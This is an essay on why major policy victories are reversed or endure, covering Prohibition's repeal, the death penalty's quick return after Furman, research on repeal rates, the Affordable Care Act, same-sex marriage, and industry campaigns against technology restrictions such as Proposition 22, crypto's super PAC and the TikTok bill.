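National Prohibition is the clearest case of complete policy reversal in American history. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and a year later it became illegal to make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks. In December 1933 the states ratified another amendment repealing the Eighteenth, which remains the only amendment ever repealed.

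The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, had led the campaign for Prohibition. It organized through churches and backed candidates of either party who would vote against alcohol. In Ohio it targeted seventy hostile legislators and drove them all from office, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. Near the end of the campaign, its annual budget was about $2.5 million.

After ratification, churches considered the battle won and gave less, as Westerville History Museum's *The Unraveling of National Prohibition* reports. The League's leaders also disagreed about what to do next. Wayne Wheeler, the chief lobbyist, wanted to press officials to enforce the law, while Ernest Cherrington wanted to persuade people not to drink, according to the museum's *Post-Ratification*.

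The League's most famous donors, the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller and his son, kept giving after ratification. Dighe calculates in *Reversal of Fortune* that they gave the national, New York and Ohio branches $305,333 in the four years after ratification, nearly as much as in the previous twenty. They later lost confidence. The head of the New York branch falsified its accounts when donations were low, and a jury convicted him of forgery in 1924. The younger Rockefeller gave that branch nothing in 1923 or 1924, and he stopped supporting the League after 1926.

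Even so, the League was much richer than its opponents for most of the 1920s. According to TIME, its national funds for assisting enforcement came to about $500,000 a year between 1921 and 1925, and its state branches raised millions more. The leading repeal group and its state branches together collected about $160,000 a year over roughly the same period.

The Anti-Saloon League could still punish politicians. In 1926 it and its allies ran a third candidate against James Wadsworth, a New York senator who opposed Prohibition. The candidate drew 232,000 votes and Wadsworth lost by 116,000, although the winner also opposed Prohibition. Wadsworth then gave 131 speeches for repeal.

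### Opponents from outside the liquor trade

The people who had lost most from Prohibition soon gave up fighting it. Brewers and distillers had opposed ratification, but afterward they switched to products such as soft drinks and ice cream or went out of business. The brewery workers' union lost members and income, which left it less able to keep fighting. Prohibition weakened its most obvious opponents, much as Reagan's firings later destroyed the air traffic controllers' union. Most people also thought a constitutional amendment was impossible to repeal.

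William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer with no financial interest in alcohol, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) with a few friends in November 1918, two months before the Eighteenth Amendment was ratified. Stayton mainly objected to the federal government taking over a local matter. The association let people from the liquor trade join only as nonvoting members, but critics still called it a front for brewers. Kyvig notes that it endorsed 249 congressional candidates in 1922, some of whom publicly rejected its support.

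In 1928 a group of wealthy members took control of the association. Pierre du Pont, who had run the DuPont chemical company and General Motors, reorganized it like his companies, with a powerful executive committee. A new research department received $100,000 a year to document Prohibition's failures. Du Pont, two of his brothers and four other men supplied almost 29 percent of the association's income over the next five years, though more than nine in ten contributors gave modest sums.

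Supporters of Prohibition accused these men of wanting a liquor tax to replace their own taxes. Irénée du Pont, one of the brothers, had said that such a tax could save General Motors $10 million. Kyvig considers taxes only one of their concerns, since they had complained about crime and federal power for years before they said much about revenue. The timing supports his view, but it does not show how much they would have given without the prospect of tax savings.

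Several leaders of the repeal campaign had once supported Prohibition. Pierre du Pont approved of the amendment until about 1925, when Stayton suggested that he ask officials and factory managers how the law was working. The federal Prohibition commissioner replied that the whole country was dry except Detroit. Du Pont believed his own managers, who reported bootlegging and worsening conditions.

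Pauline Sabin, a Republican organizer from New York, had supported Prohibition because she thought it would help her two sons. At a congressional hearing in 1928, the head of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union said she represented the women of America. Sabin recalled thinking, "Well, lady, here's one woman you don't represent." The next year she founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which argued that illegal bars and disrespect for the law were harming children. Temperance campaigners had long promised to protect the home, and the scholar Alison Staudinger called Sabin's argument "home protection redux" (National Geographic, 2020).

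Sabin's group claimed 100,000 members within a year and 1.1 million by the 1932 election. Kyvig thinks the figures are somewhat exaggerated, but even half the 1932 total would have exceeded the temperance union's claimed membership of under 400,000. Politicians could no longer assume that nearly all women supported Prohibition.

Some of the supporters the League lost had therefore changed sides. A supporter who leaves because the work seems finished may return when the law is in danger, but one who has changed sides may help repeal it. In June 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had never drunk alcohol, called for repeal in a letter that newspapers published across the country.

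### Why repeal came in 1933

Three explanations compete: the opponents organized, enforcement failed, and the Depression made the government desperate for money.

Many supporters of Prohibition changed their minds because enforcement failed. The law did reduce drinking. The historian Kerr estimates that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level in the early 1920s, then rose somewhat. But the law brought smuggling, bribery and crowded courts. In 1931, nine of the eleven members of a presidential commission mentioned the lack of public support for Prohibition, although the commission's official summary opposed repeal.

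Public opinion was turning against Prohibition before the economy collapsed. In 1924, 50.5 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a state prohibition law, but in 1928 about 63 percent favored asking Congress to repeal the Eighteenth Amendment. In April 1929, six months before the stock market crash, Wisconsin voted by a similar margin to repeal its enforcement law.

This shift had little effect in Washington. In 1928 Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, won the presidency easily, and voters elected the driest Congress yet. The AAPA intervened in 56 congressional races and its side won 19. Eleven of those winners were incumbents, and in five of the other races the AAPA had approved both candidates, so it could claim only three real gains. Thirteen states were enough to block a constitutional amendment, and most politicians still considered repeal hopeless.

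The Depression changed that, partly through its effect on revenue. A TribLive article by a researcher who has co-written work on the subject argues that Congress could afford Prohibition only because the new income tax had replaced the liquor tax. By 1920 income taxes supplied two-thirds of federal revenue. When incomes collapsed, so did income tax receipts, and a liquor tax became attractive again. The AAPA predicted that legal alcohol would bring in over $900 million a year. The government collected about $260 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1934, though spirits were legal for only the last seven months of it.

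The other effect was on elections. The Democrats promised to repeal Prohibition in 1932 and won by a landslide, mostly because of the economy. In March 1932, 187 House members voted for a proposal to change the amendment. In December, before the newly elected members took their seats, 272 members of the same House voted for repeal, six short of the required two-thirds. Drinking and crime had hardly changed in those nine months, so the election must have persuaded many members to switch.

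Congress approved repeal in February 1933, and the opponents' organizations then made ratification much faster. They wanted elected state conventions to ratify the new amendment, because rural drys had too much influence in many legislatures. No state had a procedure for holding such conventions. A small group called the Voluntary Committee of Lawyers wrote a model bill and sent it to every legislature in session, and 39 states had made arrangements within four months. Jouett Shouse, the AAPA's president, had estimated that missing those legislative sessions could delay repeal by up to two years. About 73 percent of voters favored repeal, and Utah completed ratification on December 5, 288 days after Congress had acted.

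Failed enforcement was probably the main reason Prohibition lost support, and the Depression was the main reason it ended when it did. The du Ponts played no part when Norway abandoned its prohibition law in 1927 and Finland in 1932, which suggests that such laws were hard to sustain wherever many people wanted to drink. But repealing an American constitutional amendment required much broader agreement than repealing a Norwegian law. Opponents' organizing mattered most once the Depression had brought them the votes. Without the Depression, they might have legalized beer and persuaded more states to refuse to enforce Prohibition, while the amendment itself stayed in place for many years.

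The drys hardly fought back in 1933. According to Kyvig, they behaved as if the battle was already over, and the League had little money left after the Depression and a series of scandals. Repeal's supporters also relaxed early, as donations to the AAPA fell after the 1932 election. In July 1933 Sabin said she would fight for repeal and temperance "for the rest of her life," but TIME reported that she announced her organization would disband once repeal was certain. National Prohibition never returned, so these winners could demobilize completely without losing what they had won.

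### A reversal in four years

The death penalty returned much faster than legal alcohol did. In June 1972, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Furman v. Georgia* to strike down the death penalty as states then applied it. The decision spared about 600 prisoners awaiting execution, and many observers thought the United States would never execute anyone again.

Two of the five justices in the majority considered the death penalty unconstitutional in all cases. The other three objected to the way states used it, because judges and juries could choose almost at random which murderers would die. States could therefore try to satisfy those three by writing stricter rules.

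Florida passed a new death penalty law within six months, and 35 states had done so by 1976. Some states made death mandatory for certain murders. Georgia instead required a separate sentencing hearing. The jury normally had to find at least one of ten listed aggravating circumstances before it could impose death, and the state's highest court then had to review each death sentence.

In *Gregg v. Georgia* in July 1976, the Court upheld Georgia's death penalty system by seven votes to two. It rejected mandatory death sentences in companion cases the same day. *Gregg* did not overrule *Furman*, because states still had to guide the jury's choice, but it ended the nationwide halt to executions. Utah executed Gary Gilmore the following January.

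The prosecutors, police associations and state attorneys general who lost in *Furman* already had offices and access to legislators, and most of the public agreed with them, so they didn't need to build a movement. In Gallup polls, support for the death penalty rose from 42 percent in 1966 to 50 percent in March 1972 and 57 percent that November. *Furman* may have caused some of the increase after March, but support was growing before the decision.

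The winners were in a weak position because the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the civil rights law group that had led the court challenge to the death penalty, had no mass movement behind it that could pressure 35 legislatures. Its lawyers had argued that Americans no longer accepted executions. The losers responded with new laws that undermined this argument, and the main opinion in *Gregg* cited those laws as evidence that society still supported the death penalty.

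### Why erosion is harder to answer than repeal

*Furman*'s defenders could see what the legislatures were doing, but they lacked the votes to stop it. Winners who still have public support can fight open repeal more easily than erosion, because repeal gives them a deadline, a clear choice and an opponent to name. Erosion can defeat even popular policies because each fight is too small to be worth the effort.

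Suppose a policy is worth $10 million to its supporters, and every campaign to defend it costs $1 million and succeeds. They would spend $1 million to prevent repeal. But suppose opponents instead propose 20 separate cuts, each removing $500,000 of the policy's value. Stopping each cut would cost $1 million and save only $500,000. If supporters judge every cut separately, they will let all 20 pass and lose the whole $10 million. Fighting all 20 would cost $20 million, twice what the policy is worth to them.

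The supporters can avoid this problem by making each defense cheaper. If a permanent legal staff costs $3 million and stops 16 of the 20 cuts, it saves $8 million. Such a staff is most useful in quiet periods, when donors see the least need for one. The opponents, for their part, have to pay for 20 attacks, and a group that depends on brief surges of anger may not last through all of them.

Cuts to a policy often fall on supporters with little political influence, as the ban on Medicaid funding for abortion did, so the movement's better-off members may notice no change in their own lives. People can also get used to each reduced level of protection and judge the next cut against it. Officials who enforce a law weakly can blame a lack of staff or more urgent work, and supporters may find it hard to prove that anyone meant to undermine the law.

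Throughout the 1920s, the drys could defend Prohibition in elections and in Congress, where they won heavier penalties for violations as late as 1929, but they could not make New York's police pursue bootleggers. Each year of weak enforcement gave former supporters another reason to think the law had failed.

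## How often landmark victories are reversed, and which ones last

Most landmark victories survive much longer than National Prohibition, which lasted less than fourteen years, or the Supreme Court's halt to executions, which lasted four. Several political scientists have tried to measure how long such victories last, and their answers depend heavily on what they count as a reversal.

### Counting repeals

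The political scientist Jordan Ragusa searched a legal database for repeals of provisions in a standard list of landmark federal laws passed between 1951 and 2006. He described the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010). The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily. According to Good Authority, it peaks at about 13 percent per two-year Congress and drops to perhaps 3 percent after 40 years.

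Ragusa counted a law as repealed if it lost a single provision, so his figures overstate how often the losers got what they wanted. Even if the risk were 13 percent in each of the first five Congresses, half of the laws would still have every provision after ten years. The risk starts below 13 percent, so the true share is higher.

Large laws are more likely to lose at least one provision because they have more of them. Ragusa estimated that the Affordable Care Act had a 52 to 69 percent chance of losing a provision in a single Congress, depending on party control. The estimate was high mainly because he guessed that the law had 1,300 provisions. In April 2011 Congress repealed a rule about tax forms for businesses that many Democrats also disliked, but it left most of the law in force.

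Complete terminations are rarer. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Patashnik summarized their findings in an interview with the Niskanen Center. In its first decade, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing form, but only a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent of programs ended within 20 years.

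Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched newspapers and reference books and found 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per Congress. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned from a long period in the minority. Because the study started from repeals, it can't show what share of laws survive.

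LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) finds that a typical increase in party unity roughly tripled the chance of repeal when a party had newly taken over Congress, as the Republicans had in 1995, but made no difference when the party had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Opponents who win over a party may therefore have to wait many years for a chance to reverse their loss, as the antiabortion movement did. Tax laws and wartime laws were also unusually vulnerable to repeal, and Patashnik adds that laws passed by one party alone fared worse than bipartisan ones.

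Patashnik thinks old laws are safer because a new law needs time to build a constituency. But the average risk of repeal could fall as laws age even if no individual law became safer. Suppose half of all laws are controversial and face a 20 percent risk of repeal in every Congress, while the other half face a 2 percent risk. The average risk starts at 11 percent. Among surviving laws, it falls to about 7 percent after five Congresses and 4 percent after ten, because most of the controversial laws have been repealed. A law that many people still hate after 30 years may be at greater risk than the average law of its age.

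Even the largest repeal campaigns usually fail. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) used newspaper coverage and party platforms to identify three major domestic repeal drives since 1900, against Prohibition, the Affordable Care Act and the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded. Democratic platforms called for repealing all or part of Taft–Hartley nine times between 1948 and 1980. The clause that unions most disliked, which lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, is still in force. These laws stop employers and unions from requiring workers to pay union fees, and 26 states had them in 2023.

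### Evidence from close votes

Survival rates don't show how much a victory mattered, because a popular policy might have arrived later anyway. Zach Freitas-Groff's paper *Persistence in Policy*, summarized in *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff 2023), tries to solve this problem by tracing more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

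His method, regression discontinuity, compares measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. A measure that won 50.5 percent of the vote and one that won 49.5 percent probably had similar campaigns and public support, and bad weather or a confusing ballot could have swapped their results. Researchers can therefore treat the outcome as almost random. If the two groups have different histories afterward, passing probably caused the difference.

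After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the measures that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. On the simplest reading, out of every 100 measures that barely passed, about 40 would have been in force anyway, 40 were in force only because they had won the original vote, and 20 were no longer in force. Some charities that fund campaigns had assumed a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the benefit probably lasts at least ten times as long.

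Measures that narrowly passed were much more likely to be in force later than measures that narrowly failed. The gap would be small if narrow victories usually led the winners to relax and the losers to organize until they won. About 40 percent of failed measures later came into force, while about 20 percent of successful ones disappeared, so supporters of a new policy seem to have recovered from losing the first vote about twice as often as opponents did. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the original campaigners.

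The study can't show how often the losers organized, because it records only whether a policy was in force. A policy that survived may have faced decades of opposition or none. The study would also miss cases where officials stopped enforcing a law that was never repealed. Freitas-Groff looked for signs that policies provoked a backlash against themselves and found slight ones. He did not test whether a victory made it harder to pass other policies for the same cause.

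Landmark victories are probably less persistent than the average policy he studied. Policies that directly affected more people, or that received more news coverage before the election campaign, were modestly less persistent. Victories in Congress may also matter less than victories at the ballot box. In his much smaller sample of federal legislation, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

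Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention. Interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then returns to normal, so few people try to change the result. He found no evidence that policies changed voters' minds or built their own support. If he is right, most winners can safely stop campaigning because their opponents will too.

Backlash may be spreading to more issues. The 1960s articles in Patashnik's newspaper archive are mostly about civil rights. More recent ones also cover health care, education, immigration, trade and the environment, and three of the five years with the most articles fell between 2016 and 2019. On Trending Globally, he attributed the spread to polarized parties, rapid cultural change and a federal government that does more than it used to. Because the archive leaves out laws that drew no backlash, it can't show whether a typical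 law is now more likely to provoke one. A government that acts on more issues would produce more backlash stories even if the chance of backlash to each law stayed the same.

### Same-sex marriage

The history of *Roe* gave reason to expect trouble for same-sex marriage. A year after the Massachusetts court ruling of 2003, eleven states voted on the same day to ban same-sex marriage. In 2008 California's voters overturned their state supreme court's ruling allowing it less than six months after the decision. When the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, opponents had a sympathetic party, thousands of churches and two decades of campaign experience. Freedom to Marry, which had coordinated the national campaign for same-sex marriage, closed within a year.

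Same-sex marriage nevertheless remained legal nationwide in 2026. Public support had grown throughout the conflict, rising in Gallup polls from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015 and 71 percent in 2022.

Bishin and his colleagues tested for the opinion backlash many had predicted. They randomly assigned some people to read about advances in gay rights, and also compared opinion before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 rulings on marriage. They found no backlash among the general public or the groups most likely to dislike gay people. These tests could detect only fairly quick reactions, but the polls suggest no slower national reaction followed.

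Later studies are a little less reassuring. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after *Obergefell*. People came to see others as more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions didn't change. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analyzed almost a million responses to online tests of attitudes toward gay people. Bias was already declining, and in states that passed their own legalization, it then declined about twice as fast. In the 15 states where legalization came only from the federal government, bias increased afterward. This increase is the best evidence of an opinion backlash, though the respondents were volunteers on a website and may not represent their states.

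Gallup found that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025. The ruling probably didn't cause this, because Republican support kept rising for years after it. The parties' fight over transgender rights is a more likely cause. Overall support was still 68 percent in 2025.

Opponents of same-sex marriage are still trying to reverse *Obergefell*. The Southern Baptists called for its reversal in June 2025, and that November the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky official who had refused to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples. If the Court did overturn *Obergefell*, a 2022 law would still require the federal government and every state to recognize same-sex marriages performed where they are legal, but states could refuse to perform new ones.

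The difference from abortion probably depends largely on who would lose from a reversal. The Williams Institute, a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated in 2025 that the United States had more than 800,000 married same-sex couples. Their relatives and neighbors can see what a reversal would threaten. Abortion is usually private, and a woman who had one years ago would not lose anything she has now if the law changed. Same-sex marriage also places very little burden on other people, so its opponents have had more success seeking religious exemptions than attacking the marriages themselves.

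### How the Affordable Care Act survived

Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act in the six years before they took control of both Congress and the presidency in 2017, as Ragusa and Birkhead recount in *Congress in Reverse*. They then used a budget procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed a repeal bill in May, but in July the Senate rejected a much narrower version 51 to 49, with three Republicans voting against it.

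By then about 20 million people had gained insurance through the law. Angry constituents filled town hall meetings, and Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that Medicaid helped save the law. Millions of people relied on the program, as did hospitals, insurers and governors of both parties, who had better access to senators than most patients did. The beneficiaries' resistance made the vote close enough for repeal to fail, but John McCain, who cast the deciding vote, also objected to the rushed way his party had written the bill.

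Beneficiaries protected the parts of the law that helped them, and many of the other parts disappeared. Scheffler (2024) calls these the law's "ghosts". In December 2017 Congress repealed the tax penalty for people without insurance. It later abolished the tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to limit Medicare spending, neither of which had taken effect. Economists had expected both to slow the growth of health costs, which would have helped almost everyone slightly. But the tax would have hurt people with generous plans, and the board threatened the income of hospitals and doctors.

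The Supreme Court weakened the expansion of Medicaid in 2012 by ruling that states could refuse it. Ten states were still refusing in February 2024, according to Mayhew and Yan. In 2025 Congress added work requirements for many adults covered by the expansion.

Scheffler traces some of the losses to tradeoffs between getting the law enacted and making it secure. For example, postponing most of the benefits until 2014 reduced the law's estimated ten-year cost, which helped it pass. But for several years people saw the taxes and new rules without getting much in return.

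The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, an earlier health law, made the same mistake, and Congress repealed it in 1989. It protected older Americans from very large medical bills, but it charged better-off older people an extra tax before most of the benefits began, and many of them already had private insurance for the same costs. The people the law was supposed to help led the campaign against it. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* notes that the case doesn't meet all of Ragusa's conditions for a successful repeal. Democrats controlled Congress both when the law passed and when it was repealed, so no party had returned to power determined to undo the other's work.

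### What makes a policy last

Policies can also last because people reorganize their lives or businesses around them, an idea Coate and Morris (1995) formalized in *Policy Persistence*. Suppose a farmer would earn $50,000 a year growing sugar beets with a government subsidy, or $45,000 growing wheat without one. Before she chooses a crop, the subsidy is worth $5,000 a year to her. Once she has replaced her wheat machinery with beet machinery, losing the subsidy would cut her income to $20,000. She would now pay up to $30,000 a year to keep it, six times as much as before, even though it does no more good. Coate and Morris show that governments can keep a policy even when an alternative would leave everyone better off.

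Airline deregulation, one of the cases in Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk*, also lasted partly because of companies' investments. After Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978, the airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports. New low-cost airlines entered the market and had strong reason to oppose a return to the old rules, so the industry could not unite against the reform. Congress also abolished the agency that had controlled fares. The tax reform of 1986 did much less to change the politics around it. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it left the same congressional committees in place, and the same lobbyists went back to them to ask for new breaks.

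Freitas-Groff's finding that policies don't build their own support seems to conflict with these cases. *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* (2020) argues that a surviving policy's most important supporters may not be voters, which may partly explain the conflict. Airlines, for example, can defend a law effectively without changing public opinion. It also seems likely that most policies survive because nobody attacks them, and that a strong constituency matters mainly for the few that are attacked. Landmark victories are more likely than other policies to be attacked.

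Legal and political barriers to repeal give a policy's constituency time to form. Ragusa estimated that the risk of repeal falls by about 25 percent under divided government and by about 20 percent when the enacting party keeps a majority in at least one chamber. These barriers offer less protection against weak enforcement or budget cuts. They also can't save a policy that has lost almost all its supporters, as the end of Prohibition showed.

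A public health regulation may save many lives by slightly reducing the spread of a disease, but people don't know which infections they avoided. Patashnik thinks it is much harder to build a broad coalition around rules that prevent harm than around a monthly pension, and a frontier AI pause would have the same problem.

### Designing policies to limit backlash

In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik (2019) proposes eight strategies, each with a drawback, for protecting policies that serve scattered or poorly organized groups.

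| Strategy | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| Make a program more redistributive only after it is well established | Poorer people wait years for the full benefit |
| Recognize that a policy can threaten a group's identity or status | Accommodating that group may disappoint the people the policy is meant to help |
| Rely more on taxes that people rarely notice | Voters can't easily judge what the policy costs them |
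| Assess the risk of backlash while designing the policy | Supporters may abandon a good policy for fear of a reaction that would never have come |
| Balance the party's activists against its less committed supporters | Activists may not defend a compromise they dislike |
| Weaken the institutions that support self-interested opponents | The other party may use the same method when it returns to power |
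| Divide opponents by giving them different interests | Exemptions and side payments make the policy more expensive or less effective |
| Win over some members of the opposing party | Their price may be a much weaker policy |

Parties can easily underestimate the harm of disappointing activists. A party needs moderate votes to pass a law, but activists are most likely to watch how officials carry it out and to object when someone weakens it. Winning over opponents has the best statistical support as a way of making a law last, since party-line laws are more vulnerable to repeal. But the opposing party may refuse to cooperate whatever it is offered, as Republicans did over the Affordable Care Act.

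Supporters who can't afford to make every program permanent also have to decide which ones should expire. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik advised Democrats to set early expiration dates for the programs with the strongest constituencies, such as dental coverage for older Americans, because Congress would feel pressure to renew them. He said programs with scattered beneficiaries should last at least a decade, since they might need that long to become secure.

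This advice is risky even for popular programs. In 2021 Democrats temporarily increased the Affordable Care Act's insurance subsidies, and in 2022 they extended the increase for three more years. By 2025 more than 20 million people were receiving the larger subsidies. Republicans controlled Congress that year, and the increase expired at the end of it. Opponents didn't need to pass a repeal bill, because the law ended the increase automatically.

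## How firms, users and patients have fought technology restrictions

Technology companies and their customers have often been better at protecting something people already use than the millions of people who could not save their larger health insurance subsidies in 2025. Of six American restrictions on technology that can be roughly compared, companies, users or patients fought four hard, while the other two lasted for decades with little organized opposition.

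### Patients and stem-cell research

Embryonic stem cells can become almost any type of cell, and researchers hoped to use them against diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. Obtaining them usually destroys an embryo a few days old, which many opponents of abortion consider killing. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money.

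In November 2004, Californians voted on Proposition 71, a plan to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research and spend about $300 million a year for a decade. The money would pay for work that the federal government had refused to fund (Knight 2004, *California Says 'Yes' to Stem-Cell Research*). Supporters put federal spending on human embryonic stem cells at about $25 million a year, a twelfth of what California was proposing.

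The campaign raised more than $25 million from Silicon Valley investors, billionaires such as Bill Gates and wealthy parents of sick children, according to Beliefnet (2004). Opponents raised about $400,000, nearly half of it from one evangelical millionaire. The measure won 59 percent of the vote on the day Bush won a second term.

Many of the patients waiting for a treatment already had organizations to represent them. The presidents of the American Diabetes Association and the Parkinson's Action Network signed the official argument for Proposition 71. The measure reserved seats for patient advocates on the board of the institute that would distribute the money, which gave them a lasting role in defending it.

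Proposition 71 got around the federal limits without ending them. Opponents' lawsuits held up the California bonds until 2007, and Bush vetoed two bills that would have loosened his policy. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, after seven and a half years. The California institute ran out of money for new projects in 2019, and the next year voters approved another $5.5 billion with only 51 percent in favor, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. Support may have fallen because the federal government was no longer blocking the research, but the second measure also authorized nearly twice as much money and came during the COVID-19 pandemic.

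### Uber, Lyft and Proposition 22

The companies that fought California's gig-work law had much more to lose immediately. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court limited which workers a business could treat as independent contractors, who have no right to benefits such as overtime pay. In September 2019 the governor signed Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), which expanded the ruling. Uber and Lyft faced having to treat their drivers as employees and threatened to leave California unless they won an exemption.

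Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies backed Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that kept app-based drivers as contractors but gave them some wage guarantees and benefits. According to Ballotpedia, supporters raised $202.9 million, mostly from these companies, while opponents raised $19.7 million, mostly from unions. It was the most expensive ballot measure campaign in the state's history. The companies advertised on television and sent messages through their own apps, which reached many voters who used their services. In November 2020, about 58 percent of voters approved the measure.

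Transport Topics' *Uber, Lyft Spend Big, Win in California Vote About Drivers* reported that opponents said the companies had bought their own law. The spending gap makes that charge plausible, but many customers had also heard that rides might become scarcer or more expensive, which gave them their own reason to vote yes. One vote can't show how the measure would have done with equal spending.

The companies made Proposition 22 hard to undo by requiring a seven-eighths majority in the legislature to amend it. Drivers and a union challenged the measure in *Castellanos v. California* (Ballotpedia), but the state Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. In October 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize while remaining contractors, so the side that lost in 2020 got part of what it had wanted. AB 5 still applies to workers in many other industries.

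### Crypto's super PAC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock and bond markets, used existing rules to restrict cryptocurrency companies. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the agency sued a series of companies, including the exchange Binance in June 2023 and its competitor Coinbase a day later. The SEC argued that some of the digital tokens on Coinbase were securities, like stocks, and that Coinbase had listed them without the necessary approval (Fortune, 2025). Losing the case could have forced Coinbase to abandon or rebuild much of its business.

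Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz became major funders of Fairshake, a super PAC that supports crypto's allies in Congress and attacks its critics. Fairshake and two affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections. By the Friday after the vote, the candidates they backed had won all 48 of their November races that had been called, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto’s $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024), although a handful had lost primaries earlier that year.

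The largest sum, more than $40 million, went to Ohio, where Republican Bernie Moreno defeated Senator Sherrod Brown, a prominent crypto skeptic. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

Fairshake's advertisements barely mentioned crypto, because polls consistently showed that most Americans didn't care about it. In Ohio, they promised that Moreno would lower grocery bills and protect Social Security. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the real audience was other politicians. In Nevada, a Republican Senate candidate added crypto to his campaign priorities after Fairshake spent more than $14 million on advertising in other races. Because the campaign avoided telling voters it was about crypto, it is hard to believe crypto advocates' claim, reported in The Republic's *Crypto spent millions to defeat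 Sherrod Brown and elect allies*, that they owe their success to sympathetic voters.

The industry soon got most of the relief it wanted. Bloomberg Law's *SEC ‘Demolition’ of Crypto Enforcement Gets Cheers, Jeers* (2025) reported that by March 1, 2025, the SEC had dismissed or paused at least eight crypto cases in about a month, including those against Coinbase and Binance. Donald Trump's return to the presidency explains this better than Fairshake's victories do, because the president chooses the SEC's leaders and Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race.

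Crypto companies kept giving money to Fairshake after they won. Around the time of the 2024 election, it had $30 million left over and $48 million in new pledges. By May 2026 it had $165 million, and Republicans were annoyed that it hadn't committed the money to their candidates, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). The companies had reason to keep giving because a future SEC could resume the lawsuits.

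To prevent that, the industry wanted Congress to pass the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of crypto between two agencies and give most of it to the smaller one. Critics thought this would make regulation too weak. The House passed a version in 2025, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, 2026, because of Democratic opposition (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The industry had the largest political fund of any American industry, but this was not enough to get the bill through the Senate, even before the fund's worst election. In mid-November, Daodu (2026) was still weighing the bill's chances in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*.

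Fairshake spent $154.5 million on the 2026 elections, and about half of it backed losing candidates. Its spokesman counted 86 wins in 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White is a longtime critic of the industry, but her distinction between safe and competitive races is fair, since a donor can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

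Crypto groups suffered their most expensive defeat when Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate by winning a special election for Ohio's other seat. Together they had spent more than $64 million against him. In the House, Bryan Steil, who chaired a subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat.

Neither Ohio election is good evidence of what the money achieved. Trump carried the state by 11 points in 2024, so Brown might have lost without any crypto spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Democrats also won Senate races in Iowa, Kansas and Texas in 2026, so the national mood probably helped Brown that year. Still, Fairshake's influence depended partly on politicians believing it could end their careers, and after 2026 they have less reason to believe that. AI investors adopted the super PAC model before this weakness was clear.

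### TikTok's users call Congress

TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had far more American users than any crypto exchange. Many members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. On March 5, 2024, two House members introduced a bill that would require ByteDance to sell the app's American business within about six months or lose access to American app stores.

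TikTok used a notice in its app to mobilize users against the bill. The notice warned users of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP codes and told them to call their representatives (Axios, *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt*, 2024). Calls from students and business owners overwhelmed congressional offices. A House committee still advanced the bill unanimously (Semafor, *TikTok campaign against ban backfires*, 2024), and on March 13 the full House passed it by 352 votes to 65 (Miller, *US House of Representatives Overwhelmingly Passes Bill Aimed at TikTok*, 2024).

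Uber and Lyft had also used their apps to reach voters, but those voters would decide the question themselves. TikTok's users had to persuade legislators who already worried that the app could manipulate public opinion, and the sudden flood of calls the company had organized may have looked to them like proof that it could.

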